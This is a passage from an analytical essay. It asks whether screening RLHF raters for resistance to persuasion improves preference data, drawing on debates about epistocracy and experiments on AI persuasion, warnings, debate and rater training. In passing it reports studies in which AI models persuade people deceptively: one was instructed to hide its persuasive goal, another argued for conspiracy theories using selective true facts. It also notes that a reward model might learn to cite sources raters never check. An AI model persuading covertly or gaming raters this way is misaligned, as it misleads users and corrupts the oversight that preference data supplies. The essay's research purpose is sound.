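The same could happen with raters. Suppose a developer wants to know how religious users will react to certain answers, and can check the ratings against a survey of those users. Half the applicants are secular (group X) and half are religious (group Y). 40% of X and 10% of Y pass the screen. The trait that the screen measures raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 60% in X and from 80% to 90% in Y, whose members know more about religious users.

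| Applicants | Share from X | Share from Y | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who pass | 80% | 20% | 66% |
| Those who fail | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 67.5% |

Within each group, the people who pass the screen judge better than those who fail. Yet the screened pool is less accurate than both the full population and the people it excludes. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

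A quarter of all applicants already have the helpful trait, so selecting only people who have it raises accuracy by three quarters of the trait's 10-point benefit, or 7.5 points. But raising X's share from 50% to 80% lowers accuracy by 30% of the 30-point gap between the groups, or 9 points, for a net loss of 1.5 points. The screen would improve accuracy if the gap were smaller than 25 points.

These pass rates are more unequal than we would expect from research on reflection tests. With the largest correlation in that research, the more religious half of applicants would make up about 33% of those who pass a top-quarter cutoff. The gap between the groups would then have to exceed 44 points to cancel the screen's benefit if the trait adds 10 points of accuracy, but only about 9 points if it adds 2. The screen is therefore most likely to lower accuracy when the trait adds little and the people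 the screen excludes know much more about the subject.

A quota would solve the problem in this example. If the developer hired equal numbers from X and Y among those who pass, accuracy would rise to 75%. But the developer would have to know that religion was the confounder, and Ingham and Wiens argue that many confounders are hard to observe.

People's motives are one source of hidden confounders. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little practical reason to study the candidates. Some study them anyway because they enjoy having their opinions confirmed or want arguments to use against the other side. An exam on the candidates would favour these committed partisans over apathetic voters with fewer prejudices. Political hostility towards an AI company could similarly help raters pass a screen for resistance to persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment,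 people who read that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party became harder to persuade. If such people pass the screen more often, their hostility may also lead them to mark down accurate answers that seem to favour the other side.

The confounder can be something other than a prejudice or a fault in the people who pass. In another of Ingham and Wiens's examples, members of a racial minority have fewer opportunities to attend university and are less likely to pass an exam. They distrust Party B because of its history of encouraging racial division. If Party A has the better policies this time, for unrelated reasons, the people who fail the exam may choose better than those who pass. At the next election, the same distrust could lead them to choose worse. A screen for raters might likewise improve judgments about one subject and worsen them about another, so the screen's success on physics questions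 would be poor evidence that it works for jokes.

Ingham and Wiens don't object to leaving bridge design to engineers. Engineers differ from the public in gender and class, but those differences probably don't affect which of two designs they judge to be better. Selection bias outweighs the benefit of expertise only if the traits that accompany expertise push decisions strongly enough in the wrong direction. Similarly, a rater's religion or politics has no obvious effect on the arithmetic of calculating a child's dose.

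They conclude that there is no reason to expect competent voters to choose better on average, because so many influences on voting could outweigh the benefit of knowledge. They therefore see no reason to consider epistocracy seriously. They do not conclude that competent voters choose worse, or that universal suffrage produces better decisions.

### The same doubt about an open pool

Defenders of epistocracy can turn this scepticism against democracy. If educated voters may have hidden traits that make them choose badly, so may the less educated voters whom universal suffrage adds. By the same reasoning, people in a country that already restricted voting would have no grounds to expect better decisions from a wider electorate, though they could still support universal suffrage because they thought it just.

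This reply is persuasive for raters because a developer has no neutral pool to use instead. People who apply for rating work already differ from the public, and OpenAI selected the InstructGPT raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. Dropping a screen changes the mix of hidden traits just as adopting one does. The demographic objection therefore can't show that an unscreened pool would judge better, though the reply doesn't show that a screened pool would either. The developer still needs evidence about the particular change it wants to make.

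There is evidence that some institutions get better results when voters and politicians have less control over them. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022) cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that independent central banks achieve lower inflation and steadier growth than banks under closer political control, and that appointed city treasurers manage finances better than elected ones. These results make it less important to identify every bias the experts might have, but there is no comparable evidence for screening raters by how hard they are to persuade.

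### What known answers can establish

Ingham and Wiens point out that epistocrats could test their claim only if they knew which election result was best, and reasonable people disagree about that. A developer, by contrast, can give people who pass a screen and people who fail it the same questions with known answers and see which group does better. This is the strongest reason to think a screen for raters could succeed where an exam for voters might not.

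In the example with groups X and Y, the test would have to detect a difference between 66% and 68%. The developer would need about 8,700 independent judgments from each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 from each side. Both numbers would be higher if each person answered many questions, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A company that collects tens of thousands of comparisons could run either test.

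If a developer can measure accuracy directly, it has less reason to rely on a personality trait. It could choose the raters who judge most accurately on a sample of the questions they will later face. Ingham and Wiens dismiss the idea of giving votes to the people most likely to choose correctly, arguing that no real institution could identify them. A developer can identify them for questions about drug doses or code, although luck will still affect who scores well on a short test.

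Gibbons makes a related distinction between indirect and direct tests. Some critics of epistocracy argue that knowledgeable voters are less rational, citing experiments by the political scientists Taber and Lodge. In those experiments, people who scored well on a 17-item test of political knowledge were more inclined to seek out arguments for their own side and spent more effort attacking opposing ones. Gibbons replies that such tests cover only basic facts, and that the less knowledgeable participants held views just as extreme. He also suggests finding people who are both knowledgeable and rational.

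Gibbons warns that using reflection tests to select for better judgment, though it may be cheap, could give more power to irrational people if high scorers reason worse about politics. He notes research by Kahan suggesting that they might. Direct tests would check whether people change their minds in response to good evidence and can fairly state the strongest case for a view they oppose. Gibbons thinks such tests would be too expensive for a whole electorate but could work for a small council.

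A pool of raters is also small enough that the developer could test applicants' discernment directly. But short tests are too noisy to tell most applicants apart, so the developer would have to pay for long ones.

### Value questions

Many preference comparisons have no agreed correct answer. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) examines how much of political competence an exam could measure. Kogelmann thinks it could test reasoning and knowledge of current events and social science. Because there is no agreed answer to questions such as whether eating meat is wrong, an exam on morality would have to test how well people reason about ethical problems. Kogelmann accepts good ethical reasoning as reasonable evidence of moral knowledge. But he argues that no exam can show whether people are motivated to act on that knowledge, since anyone who wants a vote can claim to be motivated.

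An outward sign of good character would become less reliable once people were rewarded for showing it. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are morally motivated, and a government starts giving votes to people who volunteer. If another 100 people sign up and 30 of them are morally motivated, the morally motivated share of volunteers falls from 80% to 55%. The same could happen if a developer hired raters who seemed sceptical or impartial, because applicants would learn to appear that way. They might try harder than would-be voters, since they stand to gain paid work.

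A test can show how well a rater predicts the offence that the joke about confession would cause, but not whether she gives offence the right weight against humour. Ingham and Wiens's argument counts even more strongly against assuming that people who judge facts well also have better values. Traits that go with accuracy could shift people's values in any direction, and the developer has no answer key for checking whether the shift is an improvement.

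One response is to have a broad public judge values and tested raters judge facts. Political theorists have proposed a similar division in which citizens choose the ends of policy and officials choose the means. Landa and Pevnick object that people disagree about what counts as an end and what counts as a means. They imagine a legislature that is told to minimise innocent deaths and then bans both handguns and abortion. Many citizens would protest that the legislature had treated rights they value for their own sake as mere means.

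Raters face similar disputes. Suppose an answer about abortion gives correct figures but leaves out how many take place after 12 weeks. Whether the answer is misleading depends partly on whether the missing figure matters, and people's moral views affect how they judge that. A developer can still treat the clearest factual errors, such as a wrong dose, separately, but shouldn't assume that every judgment about accuracy is free of values.

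### From better judges to better data

The third step can fail even if the people who pass judge better on average. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* describes an argument by the political theorist Hélène Landemore that groups with varied ways of thinking can outperform groups of the most able individuals, because experts may share blind spots. Similarly, the screen in the earlier example removed everyone who fell for flattery and left a majority who fell for false figures.

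Landemore's argument doesn't show that a more diverse pool always produces better data. Landa and Pevnick point out that the theorem behind it concerns groups whose members agree on the problem and recognise a better solution when someone proposes it. In such groups, bad suggestions do no harm. In preference data, every choice affects the reward, so a rater who is easily misled can make the model worse. Whether that rater's mistakes outweigh the variety she adds depends on how often other raters make the same mistakes.

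Kogelmann similarly points out that a car with two defects isn't safer than a car with five if its two defects cause more accidents. Screening out errors due to persuasion doesn't necessarily reduce total errors, since the remaining raters may make other kinds of errors more often.

In the X and Y example, the loss is small in any case. If accuracy is the same on every comparison, the standard reward formula gives the correct answer a lead of 0.73 with the full population and 0.66 with the screened pool, so training would favour the correct answer with either.

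### How rating differs from voting

The objection that unequal power is unjust in itself is weaker for raters than for voters. Nobody has a right to a job as a rater, and companies turn down applicants for many reasons. Almost nobody rates even when a developer doesn't screen. A person who fails the screen loses a chance of paid work but keeps her vote and her other political rights. The objection still has some force, because a random sample of the public gives everyone the same small chance of influencing the model, while a strict screen reduces some people's chance to zero over a trait they may be unable to change.

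Raters' judgments also don't bind people as laws do. A user who dislikes an assistant's answer can usually ignore it or try another product. This weakens the cases both for and against the screen, because Brennan and Estlund are both concerned with power that people can't refuse. The comparison with voting is closer when people have no choice about using a system, as applicants would have none if an employer or a benefits office relied on a model to assess them.

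A rater can have far more influence than a voter. In a pool of 40, each rater supplies about a fortieth of the judgments, while a voter in an electorate of 100 million has one hundred-millionth of the vote. A model trained on those judgments may answer a very large number of people who had no say in choosing the raters. Even if each answer matters much less than a law, a bias shared by the 40 raters can affect users in countries where none of them has lived.

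Landa and Pevnick explain why a small group of decision-makers can be acceptable in a democracy. An elected representative is far more likely than an ordinary voter to decide whether a law passes, so she has more reason to study it. Voters can also remove her, which gives her a reason to consider their interests. These incentives would improve her decisions even if she took office no more competent than anyone else. If representatives turn out to be biased, voters can replace them from an open pool of candidates, so everyone doesn't have to agree in advance on who is competent.

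Raters have the influence without this accountability. The people who use a model don't know who its raters were and can't replace them. Landa and Pevnick expect that giving people decisive influence without holding them accountable may be worse than giving them neither influence nor accountability. Retesting raters every year wouldn't solve this. Landa and Pevnick argue that an electorate chosen by a new IQ test every four years would still be objectionable, even though its membership changed.

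Users can hold the developer accountable to some extent by complaining or leaving. Landa and Pevnick's mechanism works when voters can see bad results, such as a weak economy, without knowing which policy would have been better. Users can similarly notice that an assistant has become too blunt, but they are much less likely to notice that it has persuaded them of something false. Complaints are therefore more useful for correcting tone than deception, while tests with known answers are more useful for correcting factual errors.

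### What legitimacy would require

Whether people have adequate reason to accept a screen's results as fairly reached depends on which of these arguments they find convincing. On Brennan's view, a developer owes a minimum standard of competence to people who can't avoid its system. It would wrong them by knowingly using incompetent judgments, even if its raters were perfectly representative. If people could freely refuse the system, their claim to competent judgments would be much weaker.

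Estlund requires that every reasonable person could accept the reason for the exclusion. For drug doses, a developer could meet this requirement by publishing the test and showing that people who fail it approve more dangerous answers. The requirement would be harder to meet for jokes about religion, because a religious user could reasonably object to a screen that religious people pass less often. She wouldn't have to prove that the remaining raters were biased. On Estlund's view, a reasonable worry is enough to defeat the justification, and a demographic quota may not remove that worry.

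Ingham and Wiens would want evidence of a benefit before weighing it against unfairness. If the people who pass don't judge better on the relevant kind of question, the developer has no gain in accuracy to weigh against the exclusion. An unscreened pool isn't automatically legitimate either, since the people who apply may also be unrepresentative. Landa and Pevnick would care about who could detect and correct a bias after the selection. If the developer let outsiders compare the judgments of people who pass and people who fail, users would have better grounds for trust than if it asked them to rely on the test.

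*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* adds that excluding people as incompetent can lead others to take them less seriously in discussion. It proposes that people should take part in deliberation about their interests even if they aren't the best judges of those interests. By this reasoning, a developer could disregard an easily persuaded rater's verdict on a medical claim, but not her report that an assistant had pressured her.

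## Keeping a representative pool and protecting its judgment

A developer worried about persuasion can leave the pool of raters as it is and protect their judgment instead. It can train them, redesign the task so that misleading answers are less effective, or have some people judge facts and others judge values. Most of these designs cost more per judgment than screening raters, and some reintroduce a little selection.

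### A lottery followed by training

*Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra, 2021) defends a voting system built on this idea. Before each election, a random draw would select a small sample of citizens, and only they could vote, after completing training on the candidates and their policies. The draw shrinks the electorate without changing its make-up, so any change in the result should come from the training. López-Guerra's 2014 book, *Democracy and Disenfranchisement*, suggests training voters through deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study and discuss balanced material.

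A developer could invite a random sample of the reference population, pay and train those who accept, and keep everyone who finishes. It shouldn't require them to pass an exam after the training, because that would be another screen. López-Guerra accepts that quite a few participants would probably fail to absorb the training, but argues that what matters is how often the group as a whole chooses correctly. Suppose training works for 70 of 100 raters, who then pick the correct answer 80% of the time, while the other 30 pick it 40% of the time. The correct answer still gets 68% of the choices, so the reward model favours it. Removing the 30 would raise that share to 80%, but also remove their preferences on every question of taste.

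Using the lottery also avoids telling anyone that she is incapable of judging, because it rests on the assumption that nobody is competent at the start and anyone could become so.

Jason Brennan doubts that training can achieve this, because most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. He expects selecting competent people to be easier than producing them. The legal scholar Ilya Somin worries that whoever designs the training could skew it. López-Guerra replies that whoever writes a competency test could skew it just as easily. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* objects that the lottery conflicts with democratic rule. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), López-Guerra himself still judged universal suffrage better on balance, because people are more likely to see its elections as fair. These last two objections matter less for raters, since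 the public has never had an equal say in choosing them.

The main remaining skew comes from people who decline to participate. López-Guerra leaves open whether a state should make participation compulsory, but a developer can't compel anyone. If busy or distrustful people decline more often, the pool will have too few of them before training starts.

### Role-play and warnings

Some 2026 experiments suggest that even short training makes people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate model answers and choose between two responses under a reward model. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

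The researchers recruited 313 American adults online and kept 274 after attention checks and other exclusions. LLMimic was used by 141 of them, and the other 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without any good cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The LLMimic group had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot (p = 0.045, with a plausible range from 4% to 65%). Participants knew that no real money was at stake, which may have made all three requests easier to accept.

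LLMimic also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from 51 to 55 on a scale that runs to 70. But neither self-reported literacy nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, and neither explained the tutorial's effect. To check whether such training has worked, a developer therefore has to test whether raters are still easy to mislead, rather than ask them how much they learned.

A warning takes even less effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade and that a model may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 topics, and some of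 them also learned which side the model would argue.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48%, averaging the percentage reductions across topics. In raw points, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with an average shift of 8.4 without a warning, a reduction of about a quarter. That average shift is very uncertain, so it is fair to say the warnings cut attitude change by between a quarter and a half. Telling people which side the model would take added no clear benefit. The work hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

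The content of the warning matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for a policy using the most effective prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. It moved people by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as an AI. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

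A warning may protect raters less than it protects people in a conversation. None of these experiments asked anyone to choose between two AI answers. A warning improves preference data only if it makes a rater more suspicious of the misleading answer than of the other, because equal suspicion of both leaves her preference unchanged. The participants who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more, which might help raters find the weaker answer, but nobody has tested this.

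### Whether training teaches discernment

LLMimic lowered compliance with both the charity's request and the malicious one, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance. Its effect on raters' accuracy would therefore depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose raters start out yielding to 78% of true claims and 63% of false ones, the rates Jones and colleagues found for AI advisers in their last experiment. If LLMimic cut the odds of both by 42%, the rates would fall to 67% and 50%.

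| Share of disputes in which the AI is right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 59% |
| 80% | 70% | 64% |

The 13-point fall in yielding to false claims is more than twice the reduction expected from selecting only raters who score in the top quarter on need for cognition. But if the model is usually right, this kind of training would make the data worse, as would selecting raters who resist persuasion.

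There is some reason to expect such broad effects. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies inoculation theory to AI literacy. The theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, holds that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that this resistance extends to arguments the training didn't cover. That helps raters resist new tricks in a model's responses, but it could also lead them to resist sound arguments they haven't met before.

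Warnings might be more selective. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, an even-handed warning about bias hardly reduced the AI's success at correcting economic mistakes, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning substantially reduced political persuasion. These results could mean that warnings protect people while leaving them open to facts. But the wording also differed, and only Orchinik and Rand warned that someone might have told the model to persuade. They leave the effect on accurate persuasion to future work. A developer could test this by training a random half of its raters and giving all of them true and false arguments on questions with known answers.

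It is also unclear how long the protection lasts, because all three studies measured the effect in the same session, while raters may work for months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to repeated disclosures, and a rater could see hundreds a week.

Training can also change what people like. Participants who took the LLMimic tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.2 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale) and more socially responsible (5.1 against 4.1) than the comparison group did, although both groups used the same chatbot. Raters make similar judgments when they produce preference data. The tutorial also teaches that some associations, such as assuming a nurse is a woman, are stereotypes, and raters may apply that lesson to other judgments. A developer could check for such effects by comparing trained and untrained raters on response pairs that differ only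 in tone or values.

Dropout looks like a smaller problem, at least for short interventions. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, about 1% of people left after random assignment, with or without a warning. In the second, 7.9% left without a warning, 10.3% with a general warning and 11.6% with a more specific one. If 46% of a pool favours answer A, and training causes 4 in every 100 people to leave, all of whom prefer B, support for A rises only to 48%. The top-quarter screen in the earlier example raised it to 56%. A programme lasting several days could lose many more people.

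### Changing what raters see and do

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to stop people relying too much on AI. One encourages them to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand how reliable the system is. Both can be done by changing the task, so the same people can still do it.

A simple first step is to have raters record a judgment before they read the AI's argument. This alone offers little protection, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments recorded an answer first and still gave it up very often. But it lets the developer see which answers change people's minds and in which direction. On questions of taste, the developer could also compare the first choice with the later one before deciding which to use.

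Showing people more information doesn't necessarily help them tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of displaying AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. People followed 68% of the correct advice with the simplest display and 77% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 56% to 65%. They became more trusting in general, while their discernment (the gap between the two shares) stayed at about 12 points.

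Giving raters sources may work better than giving them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. Sources can only help if raters have time to open them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that people relied on surface signals such as quotations. A model trained on the choices of hurried raters might learn to add impressive references that the raters don't read.

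In the same study, teams that began with the right answer abandoned it only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Raters may face the same risk, because they often compare two answers from one model, which may well contain the same error. A developer could reduce this risk by drawing the second answer from a different model or adding a corrected version.

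Feedback has the strongest evidence of any change to the task. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, it cut persuasion by a consistently wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. A developer could add questions with known answers to the ordinary work and show raters the correct answers afterwards. Using one comparison in ten for this would take about a tenth of the raters' time. The questions should include convincing false answers, because raters who see only a model's successes will trust it more.

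### Showing both sides

Debate gives the rater an opponent's reply to each argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates they chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, then questioned either two AI systems that argued opposite sides or a single AI adviser that was right about half the time. After three rounds, they judged the claim again.

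Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61% to 60%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about 7 points from debate.

The sessions with a single adviser are also informative about screening. When the adviser disagreed with the judges, they changed their answers at these rates:

| Judges | Yielded when the adviser was right | Yielded when the adviser was wrong | Discernment |
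|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Sceptical | 72% | 39% | 33 points |

Each rate comes from 40 to 76 sessions, and the difference in discernment could be due to chance. Still, the rates give a developer no reason to exclude COVID sceptics to get better judgment, even if the developer considers their general views mistaken.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments with 507 people, roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy after consulting one adviser was about 50%. The researchers designed the single-adviser condition to resemble an ordinary preference rater's situation, so the result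 supports showing raters a counterargument.

Judges who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. Accuracy rose further when Carro and colleagues combined the individual judgments into group votes, reaching 62.5% with majority voting and 65% with votes weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not help, so a developer can skip it.

Accepting only confident judgments could raise accuracy too. In the same data, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. If confident people have different tastes from hesitant ones, the filter would skew the data much as screening raters does. The filter is safer on factual questions, where the developer can check whether confident judgments are more accurate.

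Debate's main drawback is the time it takes. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, one judgment for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons would take about 6,000 hours, or nearly four full-time weeks for each of 40 raters, so a developer would probably reserve debate for difficult factual questions. AI judges would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help them and sometimes made them less accurate.

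Debate doesn't change how representative a pool of raters is. Carro and colleagues admitted only people who spoke English as a first language and had a 95% approval rate for earlier work on the platform. Debate is also risky on value questions, because a vivid case for one side might change what a rater says she wants without correcting any mistake.

### Separate panels for facts and values

A developer could let experts or screened raters check facts while a representative panel judges everything else. López-Guerra describes part of such an arrangement for elections, in which 50 randomly chosen economics professors score the candidates' claims about their policies and the voters learn the scores. He thinks people can use expert knowledge without being experts. Parents can decide about a child's brain surgery after consulting several neurologists, and voters who know that a policy would fail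 don't need to know why.

Suppose a user asks whether schools should require measles vaccination. Answer A recommends a requirement and gives accurate information. Answer B sets out arguments on both sides and leaves the decision to the user, but also says that the vaccine causes autism, which is false. Two panels could handle the comparison as follows:

1. The developer separates the factual claims, such as the one about autism, from choices such as whether to recommend a policy.
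2. The fact panel checks the claims against sources and rejects the one about autism.
3. An editor corrects that claim and changes nothing else, which produces a third answer, C.
4. The fact panel compares B with C, and 95% of its members choose C.
5. A random sample of the public compares A with C, and 60% choose C because they want the assistant to leave the decision to them.
6. The developer trains one reward model on both sets of choices.

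In the standard reward formula, a 95% majority corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94 and a 60% majority to a gap of 0.41. If A's reward is 0, C's is 0.41 and B's is −2.54. The model therefore ranks the balanced, corrected answer first and the balanced answer with the false claim last. It also predicts that 93% of raters would prefer A to B, although nobody compared those two.

The corrected answer is essential. If screened raters had compared only A with B, most would presumably have chosen A because B makes a false claim about autism. The reward model could then have learned that assistants should recommend compulsory vaccination, even though the raters weren't trying to answer that question about values. An unscreened pool might have chosen B for its balance and rewarded the false claim.

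A weighted average of the two panels' scores would be simpler but riskier, because a popular answer could make up for a serious error. Suppose the fact panel gives answer A 100 points and answer B 50, while the public panel gives them 40 and 60. A wins if the two scores count equally, but B wins if the fact panel's score has a weight below about 29%. Whoever sets the weights decides how popular an answer must be to make up for its errors.

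Using separate panels for facts and values at least doubles the number of comparisons for an answer that involves both, and someone has to write the correction. If the public panel is a good random sample, screening for hard-to-persuade raters doesn't skew its value judgments. The fact panel's skew still matters when some groups know more about the facts, as Catholics do about which jokes offend Catholics.

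### Who draws the line

Critics can object that facts and values don't separate neatly. "The vaccine is safe" sounds factual, but nothing is free of risk, so the claim also implies that the risk is small enough to accept. The fact panel can estimate how often side effects occur, but whether a parent should accept that rate is partly a matter of values.

Checking claims one at a time also misses answers that mislead without saying anything false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. In conversations where it complied, the AI kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without that rule. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. To catch this, a fact panel has to judge the whole answer, including what it leaves out. That judgment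 depends partly on values, as it did with the missing figure in the abortion answer.

The division is still useful despite the objection. Clearly, the fact panel should judge the false claim about autism, and the public should judge whether the assistant should recommend a policy or set out both sides. Claims in between could go to both panels. If the panels agree, it doesn't matter how the developer classified the claim. If they disagree, the developer could leave the comparison out of training or have the assistant explain the disagreement.

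Whoever classifies the claims still has considerable power. A developer could take a disputed moral assumption away from the public panel by calling it a fact. To guard against this, the developer could let panel members challenge classifications. It could also publish the classifications and test whether moving the disputed ones changes the result. López-Guerra's reply to Somin also applies here, because a developer that uses a screen has in effect sent every question to the selected raters, and so has the same power over all of them.

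200 Proof Liberals ranks eight voting systems by how little extra power they give advantaged groups. The enfranchisement lottery comes second, ahead of universal suffrage. Values-only voting comes fifth, and restricted suffrage, the closest equivalent to a screen, comes last. The ranking is based on argument rather than a trial, but it suggests that separate panels are easier to defend than a screen and harder to defend than a lottery with training.

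### How the designs compare

| Design | Protection gained | Representativeness lost | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for the top quarter in need for cognition | About 5 points less yielding | Potentially large on close value questions | Exploratory correlation among students |
| Random draw, then role-play training | 42% lower odds of yielding, with no clear distinction between good and bad requests | People who decline or drop out | One experiment by Fan and colleagues; no test of the whole design |
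| Warning about persuasion | Attitude change falls by a quarter to a half | Little, apart from possible extra dropout | Orchinik and Rand; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Feedback on known answers | Persuasion by a wrong adviser falls from 48% to 21% | None directly | One randomised experiment among students |
| Sources and more time | Uncertain | Little, unless slower work drives people away | Mixed results for displays and sources; no separate test of time |
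| Debate | 7 to 16 points more accuracy | Little, though long sessions may put people off | Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues |
| Separate fact and value panels | As good as the fact panel's checks | Little on values; more on disputed claims | No experiment on the full procedure |

The figures for these protections measure different things, so they don't give an exact ranking, and none of the experiments trained a model on the resulting preferences. But feedback and debate both improved judgment by more than the screen would be expected to, without excluding any raters. A developer can also combine them with a random draw, quotas, weights or jury learning.

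### What a developer should publish

If a developer uses a screen, outsiders need three kinds of information to judge how it affected the data. The first covers what the screen measures, where the cutoff lies, and how well it predicts accuracy on questions like those the raters will face. The developer can release old test items and keep current ones secret so that applicants can't memorise them.

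The developer should also publish the number of applicants and the pass rate for each group, including groups defined by religion and by social and economic views. The number of applicants matters because a screen that passes a quarter of every group still produces a mostly secular pool if nine in ten applicants are secular. A developer that can't legally consider demographics in hiring could collect these details in a separate, voluntary survey. It can combine very small groups to protect people's privacy.

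Pass rates can't show whether the people who pass differ from others in the same group. To find out, the developer needs judgments from a random sample of those who failed. It can pay them to judge some of the same comparisons, keep their choices out of training, and publish both groups' choices. With these choices and the pass rate, an outsider could calculate how much the screen changed support for an answer, separately for drug doses, jokes and abortion. A large change on drug doses might mean that the screen is removing mistakes, which the answer key would confirm. Jokes have no answer key, so the developer would have to justify an equally large change there in some other way.
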